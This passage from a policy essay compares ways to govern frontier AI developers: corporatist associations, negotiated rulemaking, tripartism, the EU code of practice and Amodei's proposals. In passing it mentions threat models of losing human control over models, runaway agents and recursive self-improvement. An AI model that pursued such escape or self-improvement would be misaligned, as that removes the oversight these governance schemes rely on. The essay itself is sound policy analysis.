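The associations paid compensation reliably but were slower to prevent accidents. The 1884 law allowed but did not require them to write safety rules, and the number of accidents they compensated per thousand workers rose over the first two decades. Some of the rise was presumably due to more workers learning to claim. But a firm's contributions depended mainly on its wage bill and danger class, so a careful sawmill paid much the same as a careless one. Later legislation required the associations to write safety rules.

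Today the associations operate under Book VII of the German Social Code. They adjust a firm's contributions according to its accident record, and they can fine it up to €10,000 for breaking a safety rule. The federal labour ministry has to approve the rules. Since the early 1950s, employers and insured workers have held equal numbers of seats on the governing bodies. West Germany had more than 100 reportable workplace accidents per thousand full-time workers in 1960, and Germany now has about 20. The associations don't account for all of the decline, because many people moved from factories to offices and state labour inspectors visit the same workplaces.

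Unlike the associations in Schmitter's model, the *Berufsgenossenschaften* discipline employers but hardly represent them, since German employers lobby through separate, voluntary associations. The case is good evidence that compulsory membership, levies and state-approved safety rules can work together for a long time, but it offers little support for giving the same body a monopoly on speaking for its industry.

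Frontier developers would also find the insurance harder to copy. Factory injuries are common enough for an association to work out how much more dangerous a sawmill is than a bakery. The AI accidents that worry people most would be rare or entirely new, so there is no record of losses to calculate a premium from. An association could base the premium on something easier to observe, such as late incident reports or failed security inspections, but these might not track the risk of a serious accident.

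### A licensed association of AI developers

Streeck and Schmitter wrote decades before there were any frontier developers, so applying their bargain to AI is an extrapolation. Congress might require every company that trains models above a certain capability threshold, including Meta, xAI and the developers of open models, to join one association. The government would consult this association before making rules and let it collect a levy, run incident reporting and write testing procedures for a federal agency to approve. In exchange, the companies would tell the agency about large training runs and internal use of new models, pay fines when they broke the rules, and stop lobbying against anything their association had agreed to.

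That last promise would be the most valuable, but American law makes it very hard to obtain. The First Amendment protects the right to petition the government, so Congress almost certainly couldn't order Meta to stop attacking a rule. The Supreme Court has also limited the politics of compulsory associations. In *Keller v. State Bar of California* (1990), it held that a compulsory lawyers' association could not spend an objecting member's dues on political causes unrelated to regulating the profession. An American scheme would therefore look more like German accident insurance than Swedish wage bargaining, because the association would handle discipline while lobbying continued outside it.

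The race between developers is another difficulty because it shortens their time horizons. A company that expects to automate AI research within a few years may value getting there first more than a decade of good relations with its regulator. But a company that isn't confident of winning should highly value a guarantee that its rivals will also hold back. Which attitude prevails probably varies between companies and between product launches, so a bargain that depends on it is fragile.

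The US government can hurt a developer, as it showed with its freeze on Anthropic's models, but a threat to take away the association's licence has to depend on what the association does. If officials can freeze a model without warning, a developer learns little about how to avoid it. More importantly, if the government dissolved the association, someone else would have to do its testing, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation may not be able to. As long as it can't, the association could run its programme badly and still be fairly sure of keeping it. A government that wanted a corporatist bargain would therefore have to build up its own testers first, even though the bargain is partly meant to spare it that work.

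### Companies that can lobby alone

The German sociologist Claus Offe criticised the idea that corporatism treats its participants equally. In *The attribution of public status to interest groups*, a 1980 essay about West Germany reprinted in 2019, he wrote that one way to analyse an interest group is to ask what people expect when they join and what chance they have of influencing its policies (Offe, 2019). The answers differ for workers and businesses. He also argued more broadly that business needs its associations less than labour does.

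An employer can usually replace a worker who stops work alone, so workers have little power until they organise. A company can decide on its own to invest elsewhere, and a government that worries about jobs and tax revenue will pay attention. A union that accepts public status and moderates its demands therefore restrains the main source of its members' power, while the members of a business association that does the same keep their power to invest wherever they like.

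Frontier developers fit this argument very well. Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang didn't need an association to oppose the White House's plan for a supervised testing body in the summer of 2026. Streeck and Schmitter partly concede the point, since they expected farmers and workers, who are weak and scattered, to accept discipline more readily than capitalists and privileged professionals, for whom acting alone is a promising alternative.

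Corporatists reply that the power to invest doesn't solve all of a company's problems. Employers have historically organised to stop ruinous price wars, to face unions and to keep the state from regulating them. A business may also be willing to bear some cost for the common good if it is certain that its competitors will too, but it can't get that certainty alone. OpenAI was in this position when it paused training in September 2026. So a developer has much more use for an association when it wants its rivals to slow down at the same time than when it wants officials to listen.

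This answers Offe well, but only for developers that want restraint. A company that is happy to race doesn't have this problem, so it would join an association only if the law required it.

### Six companies that sell everywhere

Corporatism also developed within nation states, while frontier developers sell their models around the world. In *From National Corporatism to Transnational Pluralism*, Streeck reviewed the European Community's failure to build a corporatist system in the 1960s and 1970s, and the decline of corporatism within its member countries after the second oil shock of 1979. He linked that decline to the single market, which he saw as inseparable from deregulation at home. In an article with the same main title, Streeck and Schmitter (1991), two of the people who had done most to develop the theory of corporatism, found no mechanism in sight that could establish corporatist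 monopolies of representation at the European level.

A corporatist could point out that Schmitter's best examples were small countries that traded heavily with the rest of the world, so openness alone doesn't rule out a bargain. American developers also have much of their staff and computing power in the United States, which makes leaving expensive. And Congress could require membership of any company that sells in the American market, wherever its headquarters are. But a Chinese developer that gave up the American market could still train whatever it liked, and the members would cite it whenever they wanted a weaker rule. A Swedish employers' federation also faced foreign competitors, but it bargained mainly over wages, and a foreign firm that paid less didn't make the Swedish agreement unsafe.

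Even if only half a dozen companies matter, someone needs the authority to inspect and fine them, and they seem unlikely to give it to anything except an association or a public agency. The president can invite their chief executives to the White House without going through an association, as he did in September, but the accord they signed there carries no penalties.

### Who would bargain with the developers

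In the classic cases, an employers' federation faced a union that could strike. Streeck and Schmitter think the two sides need roughly equal capacity to organise and to commit their members. No group that deals with AI developers comes close to matching their capacity. Business customers can switch to another supplier, but they mostly want cheaper and better models. Civil society groups can't stop a training run, though they can publish criticism and go to court.

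The developers' own employees come closest to playing the role that unions play in corporatism. They understand the systems, their employers would struggle to replace them, and more than a thousand of them signed *Pacing the Frontier*. If a few hundred senior researchers refused to work on a model, the project would be in serious trouble. But they have no union to represent them on safety, and many own shares in the company they would be bargaining with. They also share its interest in the industry's growth. A pact between AI companies and AI researchers could easily benefit both and harm the public.

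Corporatists would answer that states have helped to create the missing side before. German employers ran the accident-insurance associations more or less by themselves until the law gave workers half the seats. Congress could reserve places for independent safety researchers, insurers or consumer groups, and pay for their staff. This would be better than nothing, although Streeck and Schmitter themselves warn that associations manipulated by the state from above don't produce the right conditions. German workers also had unions outside the boardroom, whereas a consumer representative who lost a vote on testing standards could resign in protest without interrupting the developers' work.

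### People without an association

Streeck and Schmitter acknowledge that these bargains have a fairly serious deficit of legitimacy. The negotiators usually meet informally and in secret to keep outsiders and their own dissidents from upsetting the deal. They weigh one group's claims against another's by arbitrary and rather mysterious formulas. The bargains also favour well-organised groups and exclude people whose interests don't correspond to a trade or profession.

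Streit (1988) was harsher in *The Mirage of Neo-Corporatism*. He argued that private interest government would violate basic principles of democratic legitimacy and control, and found no solid theory to justify it. The German case gives some grounds for this worry. Theodor Lohmann, an official who worked on the accident-insurance bills, wrote in 1883 that Bismarck cared little about the insurance itself and wanted associations that could one day provide a chamber to share lawmaking with the elected Reichstag or replace it.

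Defenders of corporatism have two decent replies. First, parliament can keep final authority, as it did in the post-war democracies, by approving the association's rules and reserving the right to revoke its licence. Second, pluralism also excludes people, because although anyone can in theory hire a lobbyist, most lobbyists work for industry. A licensed association at least has recognised duties, and officials know who is responsible for meeting them.

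Neither reply explains how the negotiators would come to care about people who aren't there. In his introduction to Streeck and Schmitter, the sociologist Bob Jessop similarly observes that they want private interests reconciled with the public interest but don't explain how, and that they pay little attention to political parties and social movements. With AI, the people absent from the negotiations would include office workers whose jobs the models might take over and the owners of computer systems that a runaway agent might break into. Hardly any of them belong to an organisation that could commit them to a pact, so a corporatist has nobody to license as their representative.

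## Rules negotiated with regulators and outside groups

Outside groups can take part in negotiated regulation more easily than in corporatism. The regulator, the regulated firms and other affected groups draft a rule together, and a consumer group can join in even though it has nobody to discipline and can't call a strike. It mainly needs someone who understands the subject and enough money to keep sending that person to meetings.

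American federal agencies began formally negotiating rules with outside groups in 1983, so decent records exist of how long the rules took and how many were challenged in court. The European Union tried a looser version in 2024 and 2025, when nearly 1,000 participants signed up to help shape a code of practice for general-purpose AI.

### Harter's case for negotiation

Under the usual American procedure, called notice and comment, an agency publishes a proposed rule, anyone can comment, and the agency must consider the comments before issuing the final rule. By the early 1980s many lawyers thought this process had become slow and hostile. Harter (1982), in a report for a federal body that advised agencies on procedure, wrote of a "malaise of administrative law" that had lasted at least fifteen years. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Negotiated Rulemaking*, he blamed the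 defensive, arm's-length way agencies and affected parties dealt with one another.

Timing was a large part of the problem. By the time an agency publishes a proposal, it has usually decided most of it, so a company that dislikes the proposal has little to lose by exaggerating its objections and preparing to sue. *Assessing Consensus* (Coglianese, 1997) quotes Harter calling the published notice "an invitation to fight". Harter wanted the parties to meet before the agency proposed anything.

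They could then find out what each cared about most. Suppose a factory cares most about when a pollution limit takes effect, while its neighbours care most about how strict the limit is. In written comments, the factory would ask for a late date and a weak limit, and the neighbours would ask for the opposite. In a negotiation, they might settle on a late date and a strict limit. An AI developer that refuses to publish details of an unreleased model might similarly let a tester see them in confidence. Harter thought this kind of exchange was the main benefit of negotiating. He also hoped for quicker rules and fewer lawsuits, although he predicted that some parties would still sue.

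The first rule negotiated this way set how long pilots could fly without rest. The Federal Aviation Administration had tried several times to update its existing rules, which were so complicated that they had generated more than 1,000 pages of interpretation. It successfully negotiated a new version with the affected groups, and nobody challenged the result in court, as Harter reported in *The Role of Courts in Regulatory Negotiation* (1986).

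### The Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990

Congress endorsed the method in 1990 and made the law permanent six years later. The Act allows agencies to negotiate but doesn't force them to. If an agency wants to, it goes through these steps:

1. The head of the agency decides whether the rule is suitable. It should affect a limited number of identifiable interests, whose representatives are reasonably likely to bargain in good faith and to agree within a fixed time. The agency can use a convener, who talks to the affected groups and advises on whether negotiation could work.
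2. The agency publishes a notice that lists those interests and the people it proposes to represent them. Anyone who feels left out has 30 days to comment or apply for a seat.
3. The agency sets up a committee of no more than 25 members, unless its head decides that the work or a fair balance requires more. Agency staff sit on it too. A neutral mediator can run the meetings if the committee approves, and the public can attend.
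4. The committee looks for consensus, which means that every member agrees. The members can adopt a looser definition, but only unanimously.
5. If they succeed, the agency normally publishes their text as its own proposed rule. It then has to invite comments from everyone else, as it would for any other rule.

The agency therefore decides alone whether to negotiate, whom to seat and what to put in the final rule. In 1996 some student loan servicers argued in court that an Education Department official had promised to follow the negotiators' consensus. Judge Richard Posner wouldn't enforce such a promise, which he said sounded like "an abdication of regulatory authority to the regulated". The Act also bars courts from giving a negotiated rule more deference than any other rule.

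Because consensus normally means unanimity, a single public-interest group can block a deal it thinks is too soft, and a single company can also block a deal. How much leverage this veto gives them depends on what each expects the agency to do if the talks fail. A company can refuse to compromise if it expects a weak rule from the agency, but has to offer concessions if it fears a strict one.

Most questions about frontier AI fit the Act's criteria badly. The affected interests are many and hard to identify, and practitioners generally advise against negotiating rules that depend on unsettled science. A narrow question, such as what an incident report must contain, would be much better suited to negotiation than the question of what capability level should require a developer to stop training.

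### Tripartism

Enforcement can also weaken when inspectors deal with the same few companies year after year. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), legal scholar Ian Ayres and criminologist John Braithwaite proposed a remedy called tripartism. A public-interest group would get all the information that the regulator has, take part in negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and have the same right as the regulator to take the firm to court.

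They wanted to preserve cooperation between regulators and firms. A regulator that forgives honest mistakes often gets more compliance than one that prosecutes everything, because firms will tell it about their problems. But the same flexibility makes capture easy, since an outsider can't tell whether a lenient regulator is being sensible or has been won over. An informed group can tell the difference and act on it.

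A made-up example shows why this raises the price of capture. Suppose a firm would save $10 million by ignoring a safety requirement and could win over the officials with favours costing it $2 million, perhaps well-paid jobs later. The firm gains $8 million. If a group that knows everything the officials know can also sue, the firm has to win over the group too. If that would cost another $9 million, the total would be $11 million and capture would no longer pay. The group needs the information as well as the seat, because otherwise the officials and the firm could hide their deal from it.

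A firm might need little money to win the group over, by donating to it or hiring its staff. Even if no firm pays them, the group's leaders may come to enjoy their access to officials and hesitate to risk it by objecting. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed letting other groups compete for the seat, so that a group that became too lenient could lose its place to a tougher rival. They also worried about a group that was too zealous. If it sued over every minor breach, firms would stop volunteering information and the regulator would lose the benefits of cooperation.

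Competition for the seat would be weaker in AI than in, say, environmental policy. Only a few organisations outside the developers can evaluate a frontier model, and many of them depend on developers for access or hope to work with them. Giving outside groups equal access to information is also a security problem, since a file that describes how to get a model to help with a biological weapon is dangerous no matter who has it. A government could let a group's vetted experts read such material in a secure room. But then even fewer groups could compete for the seat, and the experts couldn't tell their members exactly what they had seen.

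### Time and lawsuits

Members of Congress who supported the 1990 Act expected it to save time and keep rules out of court. Cary Coglianese, then at Harvard, examined whether it had. He found that federal agencies had announced 67 negotiations by the end of 1996. Of these, 35 had led to final rules, 19 were unfinished, and 13 had been abandoned. Those 35 were among more than 47,000 final rules that agencies issued over the same period.

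Most of the evidence on speed came from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which negotiated more rules than any other agency. An earlier study by Cornelius Kerwin and Scott Furlong found an average saving of eleven months, but it covered only four negotiated rules. Coglianese looked at all twelve that the EPA had completed. These took 1,013 days on average, compared with 1,108 in Kerwin and Furlong's sample of EPA rules. Even this saving of about three months is doubtful, because Coglianese started counting when the agency announced a negotiation, while Kerwin and Furlong started when the rule entered the agency's internal files. For the four rules in both studies, this made a difference of more than four months.

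Supporters of negotiation had also told Congress that people challenged about 80% of EPA rules in court. Coglianese traced this figure to speeches by a former head of the agency and found that no systematic analysis lay behind it. When he counted the cases himself, the rate for 1987 to 1991 was 26%. It was higher for important rules, but negotiated rules did no better than the rest:

| EPA rules | Share of negotiated rules challenged in court | Share of significant rules challenged under two major environmental laws |
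|---|---|---|
| All | 6 of 12 (50%) | 77 of 220 (35%) |
| Those officially classed as major | 3 of 4 (75%) | 57% |
| The remainder | 3 of 8 (37.5%) | 30% |

The EPA's rule on cleaner gasoline shows that a negotiated consensus can still lead to lawsuits. In 1991, oil companies, carmakers, environmentalists and others reached an agreement that a trade journal described as nearly litigation-proof. Within ten days of the final rule's publication in 1994, the American Petroleum Institute, which had taken part in the negotiation, had sued over the agency's plan to publish confidential company data. An association of about 200 fuel-trucking companies, which had no representative on the committee, also sued. The rule made its members liable for carrying fuel that didn't meet the standard, and the EPA agreed to revise it.

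Harter called Coglianese's findings "fundamentally flawed". He pointed out that one of the slowest negotiated rules, on leaks from chemical equipment, had waited while Congress amended the Clean Air Act. Coglianese replied that new laws delay ordinary rules as well. He also redid part of the calculation as if the EPA had finished the leaks rule when the committee stopped meeting. On that assumption, the three major air-pollution rules the EPA had negotiated still took an average of 763 days, compared with 648 for the four major air rules in Kerwin and Furlong's sample.

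Harter made a better point about lawsuits when he told Congress in 1996 that nobody had ever challenged a negotiated rule that the agency issued intact. It is a bit unfair to blame the negotiation if a negotiator sues after the agency changes the deal. Coglianese answered that outsiders, such as the truckers, had challenged rules that the negotiators found acceptable. The Act also leaves the agency free to change the deal, so anyone who uses the procedure has to expect that it sometimes will.

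Agencies chose which rules to negotiate, so neither man could compare negotiated rules with otherwise similar ones. Coglianese argued that the choice made negotiation look better than it was, because the Act tells agencies to pick rules on which agreement is likely. He found two rules for which the EPA had rejected or given up on negotiation, and both later ended up in court. But an agency may also turn to negotiation because a rule is already causing trouble, as the aviation agency did with its rules on pilots' rest. Coglianese checked that the EPA hadn't negotiated an unusual share of major rules, but this only partly excluded that possibility.

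The numbers are also small. Six of the twelve negotiated rules went to court, and a rate of 35% would have meant about four. The figures are a good reason to doubt that negotiation saves a lot of time or prevents most lawsuits, but they are not enough to conclude that it causes lawsuits. Harter later argued that negotiation produced better rules. Coglianese (2001) replied in *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking* that Harter had offered no credible evidence for this.

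### What the participants thought

In a two-stage study published in 2000, Laura Langbein and Cornelius Kerwin interviewed 101 participants in eight EPA negotiations and about 50 in six ordinary EPA rulemakings. A draft of the results that Coglianese saw in 1997 showed little difference in overall satisfaction between the two groups. About 85% of the negotiators said the benefits of taking part at least equalled the costs, compared with 76% of participants in ordinary rulemakings, but the difference was not statistically significant.

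Negotiation did better on more specific questions. Freeman and Langbein (2000), in *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit*, drew on the same interviews and argued that the debate had focused too much on time and litigation. They concluded that negotiation was clearly better at producing information, helping participants learn and building trust. These benefits may matter more than speed for AI, because regulators and outside groups start out knowing much less than developers.

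Selection bias probably makes these results look better than they should, too. Kerwin and Langbein had trouble finding people from one bitter negotiation, over protecting farmworkers from pesticides, and dropped it from the sample. One party had walked out of those talks, and the rule took almost seven years, longer than any other negotiated rule Coglianese found. Only six of the 101 negotiators Kerwin and Langbein interviewed came from a negotiation that had failed. Negotiators who gave up months of their time may also want to believe it was worthwhile. The six ordinary rules used for comparison weren't a random sample either.

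Freeman and Langbein define legitimacy as the acceptability of a rule to those involved in developing it, so the gasoline rule could be legitimate whatever the truckers, who did not take part, thought of it. Among the participants, EPA officials gave negotiation the highest ratings, and environmental groups were significantly less satisfied than the others.

The environmental groups may have had good reason, since negotiating takes far more concentrated effort than submitting a written comment, and a large company can spare a lawyer and an engineer for months more easily than a charity can. Langbein (2002), in *Responsive bureaus, equity, and regulatory negotiation*, found that EPA negotiations appeared more responsive to participants than ordinary rulemaking. She also found that outcomes were unequal under both procedures, and may have been more unequal under negotiation. A government negotiating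 AI rules would need to pay for outside groups' time and technical advice, or the companies would get most of the benefit.

### The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

Late in the passage of the EU's AI Act, lawmakers added duties for providers of general-purpose models. The duties are broad, and a voluntary code of practice explains in detail how a company can meet them. On some points the code is more demanding than the Act's text. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) says that the Act pays relatively little attention to malicious misuse of AI agents, while the code requires extensive measures against misuse and cyberattacks.

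The Act required the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models, to organise the drafting. If the code was late or inadequate, the Commission could impose common rules instead, which gave companies a reason to take part. The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. They included Yoshua Bengio, who led the group on technical ways to reduce risk, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, who led the group on governance. Nearly 1,000 companies, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups joined when the process opened in September 2024.

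The participants commented on drafts, but the chairs wrote the text. The process didn't require consensus, so a civil society group couldn't block anything. Drafting the code was thus closer to an elaborate consultation than to a negotiation under the American Act. The big developers had more power, because a voluntary code without their signatures would have been close to useless. Each of them could threaten not to sign, which gave it something like the bargaining power of a committee member with a veto.

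The chairs also met model providers in dedicated workshops during the drafting, while the other participants relied mainly on written comments and large online meetings. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels organisation that investigates lobbying, and the German group LobbyControl complained that this had given big technology companies privileged access and weakened the code.

The Commission said providers had separate workshops because they were the ones who would have to carry out the code. It had announced the workshops at the start and promised to share the minutes with the other participants, all of whom could comment on every draft. The chairs presented the drafts as their own independent work, based on submissions from all sides.

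The two accounts largely agree about what happened. The Commission's reason for meeting the developers is good, since a rule about testing that ignores how testing works will fail. But it doesn't explain why nobody else could attend the developers' meetings with the chairs. Tripartism would have required at least letting a couple of technically competent outsiders sit in. They could have questioned a claim that some measure was impossible, which is much harder to do from minutes afterwards.

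Whether the access changed the text is harder to say. The first draft, in November 2024, listed six systemic risks that developers of the most powerful models would have to assess:

- cyberattacks;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of human control over a model;
- the use of models to automate AI research;
- large-scale persuasion and manipulation;
- large-scale discrimination.

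By the third draft, in March 2025, automated AI research and discrimination had been moved from the compulsory list of risks to those for developers to consider. Civil society groups protested, especially about discrimination. The final version of July 2025 kept the shorter compulsory list but also told developers to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. It requires outside evaluators for the most powerful models, unless the model is similarly safe to one already assessed or the developer has searched properly and found nobody qualified.

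Corporate Europe Observatory could fairly point out that the compulsory list got shorter while the companies were meeting the chairs. But the chairs could have had other reasons to shorten it. For example, the Act limits systemic risks to those specific to the most capable models, which may exclude discrimination because much smaller systems can discriminate too. Outsiders can't tell which changes resulted from lobbying without a record of who asked for each one and why the chairs agreed.

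### Who signed, and what happened next

The Commission's August 2025 list of signatories to the code had about two dozen names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show in another way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright requirements. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. None of the major Chinese developers was on the list.

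Meta's refusal to sign suggests the developers didn't get everything they wanted, but Meta still has to obey the Act. The Commission said it would judge signatories mainly by whether they kept to the code, and that it could take their commitments into account when setting a fine. A company that hadn't signed would have to explain its own way of complying and could expect more questions. Companies therefore had a reason to sign even if they disliked parts of the code.

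The AI Office promised that, for the first year, it would treat a signatory that hadn't yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could begin enforcing these duties in August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Signatories send the AI Office their safety frameworks and a report on each of their most powerful models. They also meet in a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to discuss how to apply the code.

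Outside groups have a much smaller role at this stage than they had during the drafting. The taskforce is made up of signatories, and the code requires companies to publish only summaries of their frameworks and reports, and only where this is needed to deal with systemic risks. Ayres and Braithwaite were most worried about this kind of continuing, private relationship between a regulator and a few firms. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that the Act leaves companies a great deal of discretion, and that governments are struggling to pay for the technical expertise needed to oversee AI agents properly. An AI Office without enough experts of its own would have to trust much of what companies report.

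### What open consultation brings in

Ordinary notice and comment is the obvious alternative to negotiation. Taking part requires few resources, and anyone can read what companies told the government. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected the responses to 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI issued by ten US federal agencies, and used language models to extract the sources cited in 2,664 comments.

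Businesses of all kinds cited fewer sources in their comments than any other kind of organisation. In comments of equal length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did, and universities cited about eight times as many research articles. If developers were using their technical knowledge to overwhelm regulators, one might expect their comments to be full of research. Trade associations cited legal sources about three times as often as the firms they often represent, but cited research no more than those firms did.

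Tran and colleagues had also expected businesses to cite their own work more than other organisations did, as food companies had done in an earlier study of public health consultations. They found no reliable difference. About 55% of self-citation came from 38 organisations, of which only ten were businesses and thirteen were civil society groups.

Tran and colleagues see little sign that public comments alone let industry capture regulators through information. That seems right within its limits, but counting citations misses the information that only developers have. A company that describes an unpublished test of its own model has nothing to cite, and the test may be more useful to a regulator than a dozen papers, though harder to check. Not all the businesses in the study were AI developers, and the companies that matter most can reach officials in other ways, as Wei and colleagues' interviews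 about agenda-setting and direct advocacy suggest.

Open consultation is also less open than it sounds. Tran and colleagues left out more than 10,000 comments shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals, because earlier research suggested that such comments rarely contain much substance. Regulators may well give them little weight too. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former EPA regulators, who valued comments with data and technical recommendations.

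The study doesn't measure whether any of the 2,664 comments changed a rule, and many of the consultations haven't led to one. It cites research by Susan Webb Yackee and her colleagues, who found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. It also cites Alexander Love, who looked at 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that agencies made no change to the binding text in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited a comment. He thinks that agencies often cite comments to protect themselves in court. A university's carefully documented comment may therefore be cited without changing the rule, whereas a member of an American negotiating committee can at least refuse to agree.

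## Public rules with industry kept at arm's length

Some critics of the AI industry don't want developers to have any power to refuse rules. They would leave the rules to legislatures and public agencies, which could use or ignore a developer's evidence just as they can use or ignore a comment from a university.

### The case against industry leadership

In September 2026, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which his November principles continue. He proposed that developers let in outside evaluators, that democratic governments and industry govern the pace of AI together, and that the United States seek coordination with China. Dave Karpf, who teaches political communication at George Washington University, responded within a week.

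In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei believes what he writes. But Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public, and Karpf thinks all of Amodei's proposals would benefit it. The government would make competitors adopt the tests Anthropic already ran, while Anthropic could revise its own promises whenever they got in its way. On this view, a sincere chief executive isn't much safer as a rule-maker than a cynical one, because both are under the same commercial pressure.

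Karpf also cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who pointed out that the commission could enforce the law more aggressively and hold AI companies liable for the harm their products cause. This approach needs less help from developers than most. A court hearing a claim about a cyberattack has to establish what happened, not predict what the next model will be able to do, and it can order the company to hand over documents. The drawback is that companies are held liable only after the harm has happened, and the worst accidents could cost more than any developer could pay.

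Writers on the left and the right express similar suspicion. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) calls President Trump a fool for saying no regulation is needed, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to supply the solution. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, a post for the conservative National Review, Terry (2026) describes a "chilly reception" for Amodei's ideas outside his own company.

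Amodei had compared his embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf's best point in reply is that those supervisors are there only because the government requires them and can threaten heavy fines. He thinks voluntary monitors would end up more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. This is a good argument against relying on voluntary evaluators, but a much weaker one against the legally required evaluators that Amodei was asking for by November.

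### Amodei's five principles

Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes much of the November proposal, and Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile post on a conservative blog, gives a fuller outline. Amodei wants a law with these elements:

1. **Risk assessment.** A developer would assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before releasing it. It would disclose serious incidents publicly and share sensitive details with evaluators or regulators.
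2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer would give outsiders "roughly employee-like access" to its safety practices and risk controls.
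4. **A speed limit.** For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. An agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves more capable without human involvement.
5. **Pacing.** An agency would set capability thresholds and the safety and security requirements that go with them. It would block a model that crossed a threshold without meeting the requirements, even if the model posed no imminent danger.

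Amodei suggests the Center for AI Standards and Innovation for the last job, and prefers this method to a cap on computing power. He also wants the government to follow a defined process when it blocks a model, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Anthropic has an obvious interest in such a process after the overnight freeze of its models in June, but any developer would benefit.

Two further conditions make the plan less favorable to developers. In his newsletter, thezvi, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as saying that a federal law should mainly set minimum requirements, with states free to go further in most areas. A company that complied with the law could still have to pay for harm caused by its lack of reasonable care.

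Amodei still sees value in voluntary action and describes a "Race to the Top", in which good practice at one company puts pressure on the others. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. But this pressure works on companies that care about their reputation with researchers, so he also wants a mandate to prevent the "defection of one company".

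Anthropic's own conduct supports his argument. It will voluntarily wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on improving later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. That is less than a quarter of the shortest wait he wants the law to impose on everyone.

Anthropic also postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January. It used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. InfoCom reports that more than 100 additional employees are to move into safety, security and monitoring work. These measures take time and staff, although only Anthropic knows how much the delay set back its commercial plans.

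### The ban sought by Sanders and Casar

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities, according to Common Dreams (2026). It would also pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations were in place. Casar responded to Amodei's November essay by writing that blog posts are nice but laws are better.

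They and Amodei disagree about whether anyone can make these systems safely in the next few years. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable". He thinks developers can build AI safely, doesn't want to give up its benefits, and fears that authoritarian states would build it first. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei never explains why he believes safe development is possible, or how he would find out if he were wrong.

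Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, criticize the plan on more practical grounds. They argue that regulating models one at a time is bound to fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become, so companies would carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". This is a serious objection to the second and fifth principles, since the science of testing is as unsettled as Nguyen and colleagues say.

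A permanent ban has the same problem. Somebody would have to decide whether a model surpassed human intellectual capabilities, preferably before its developer finished training it. The temporary pause would be easier to enforce, because an agency could stop every training run above a certain size without judging what each model could do. People who distrust the tests therefore have a good reason to prefer a pause to Amodei's plan.

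Another criticism is that the waiting periods are too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares Amodei to someone who drives through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and offers to slow down a little. Häggström assumes, optimistically in his view, that self-improving AI would need six more generations to become extremely capable. Waits of 14 days would then add up to 12 weeks, and waits of 60 to 90 days to between 12 and 18 months. The longer waits could give safety researchers useful time, but only if they knew what to do with it.

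Hot Air objects that Amodei's law would bind only American laboratories, while Chinese laboratories are close behind them. Amodei's answer is to block exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China, cut off its remote access to data centres, and protect American models from theft and distillation. A long pause would depend on such measures even more than his plan does.

A ban would also change what companies lobby about. They would have fewer details to bargain over, such as how long to wait or what an evaluator may see, but they would have a large financial stake in how superintelligence is defined.

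### Evaluators, auditors and private regulators

Independent verifiers, which test a developer's models or audit its safety practice from outside the company, could supply much of the expertise that governments now seek from industry. Developers would still provide information but would have no vote on the rules, and the verifiers would have no products to sell. This idea has three main versions.

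Embedded evaluators work inside the company and see its systems while it is still building them. Anthropic agreed in October to an assessment by the testing organisation METR, which reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. A regulator would need this kind of fact to set a speed limit, and outsiders could not have measured it. But Mowshowitz writes that the laboratories have not given evaluators full employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property.

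A licensed auditor has the narrower job of checking a company's controls against a standard and writing a report, after which it may have no further contact with the company. The state can decide who is qualified to be an auditor without employing the auditors.

The third version is a market in regulation. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that the government authorise several private bodies and let developers opt in to oversight by one of them. That body would verify that the developer met a heightened standard of care. In return, the developer would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. The private regulators would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of verification.

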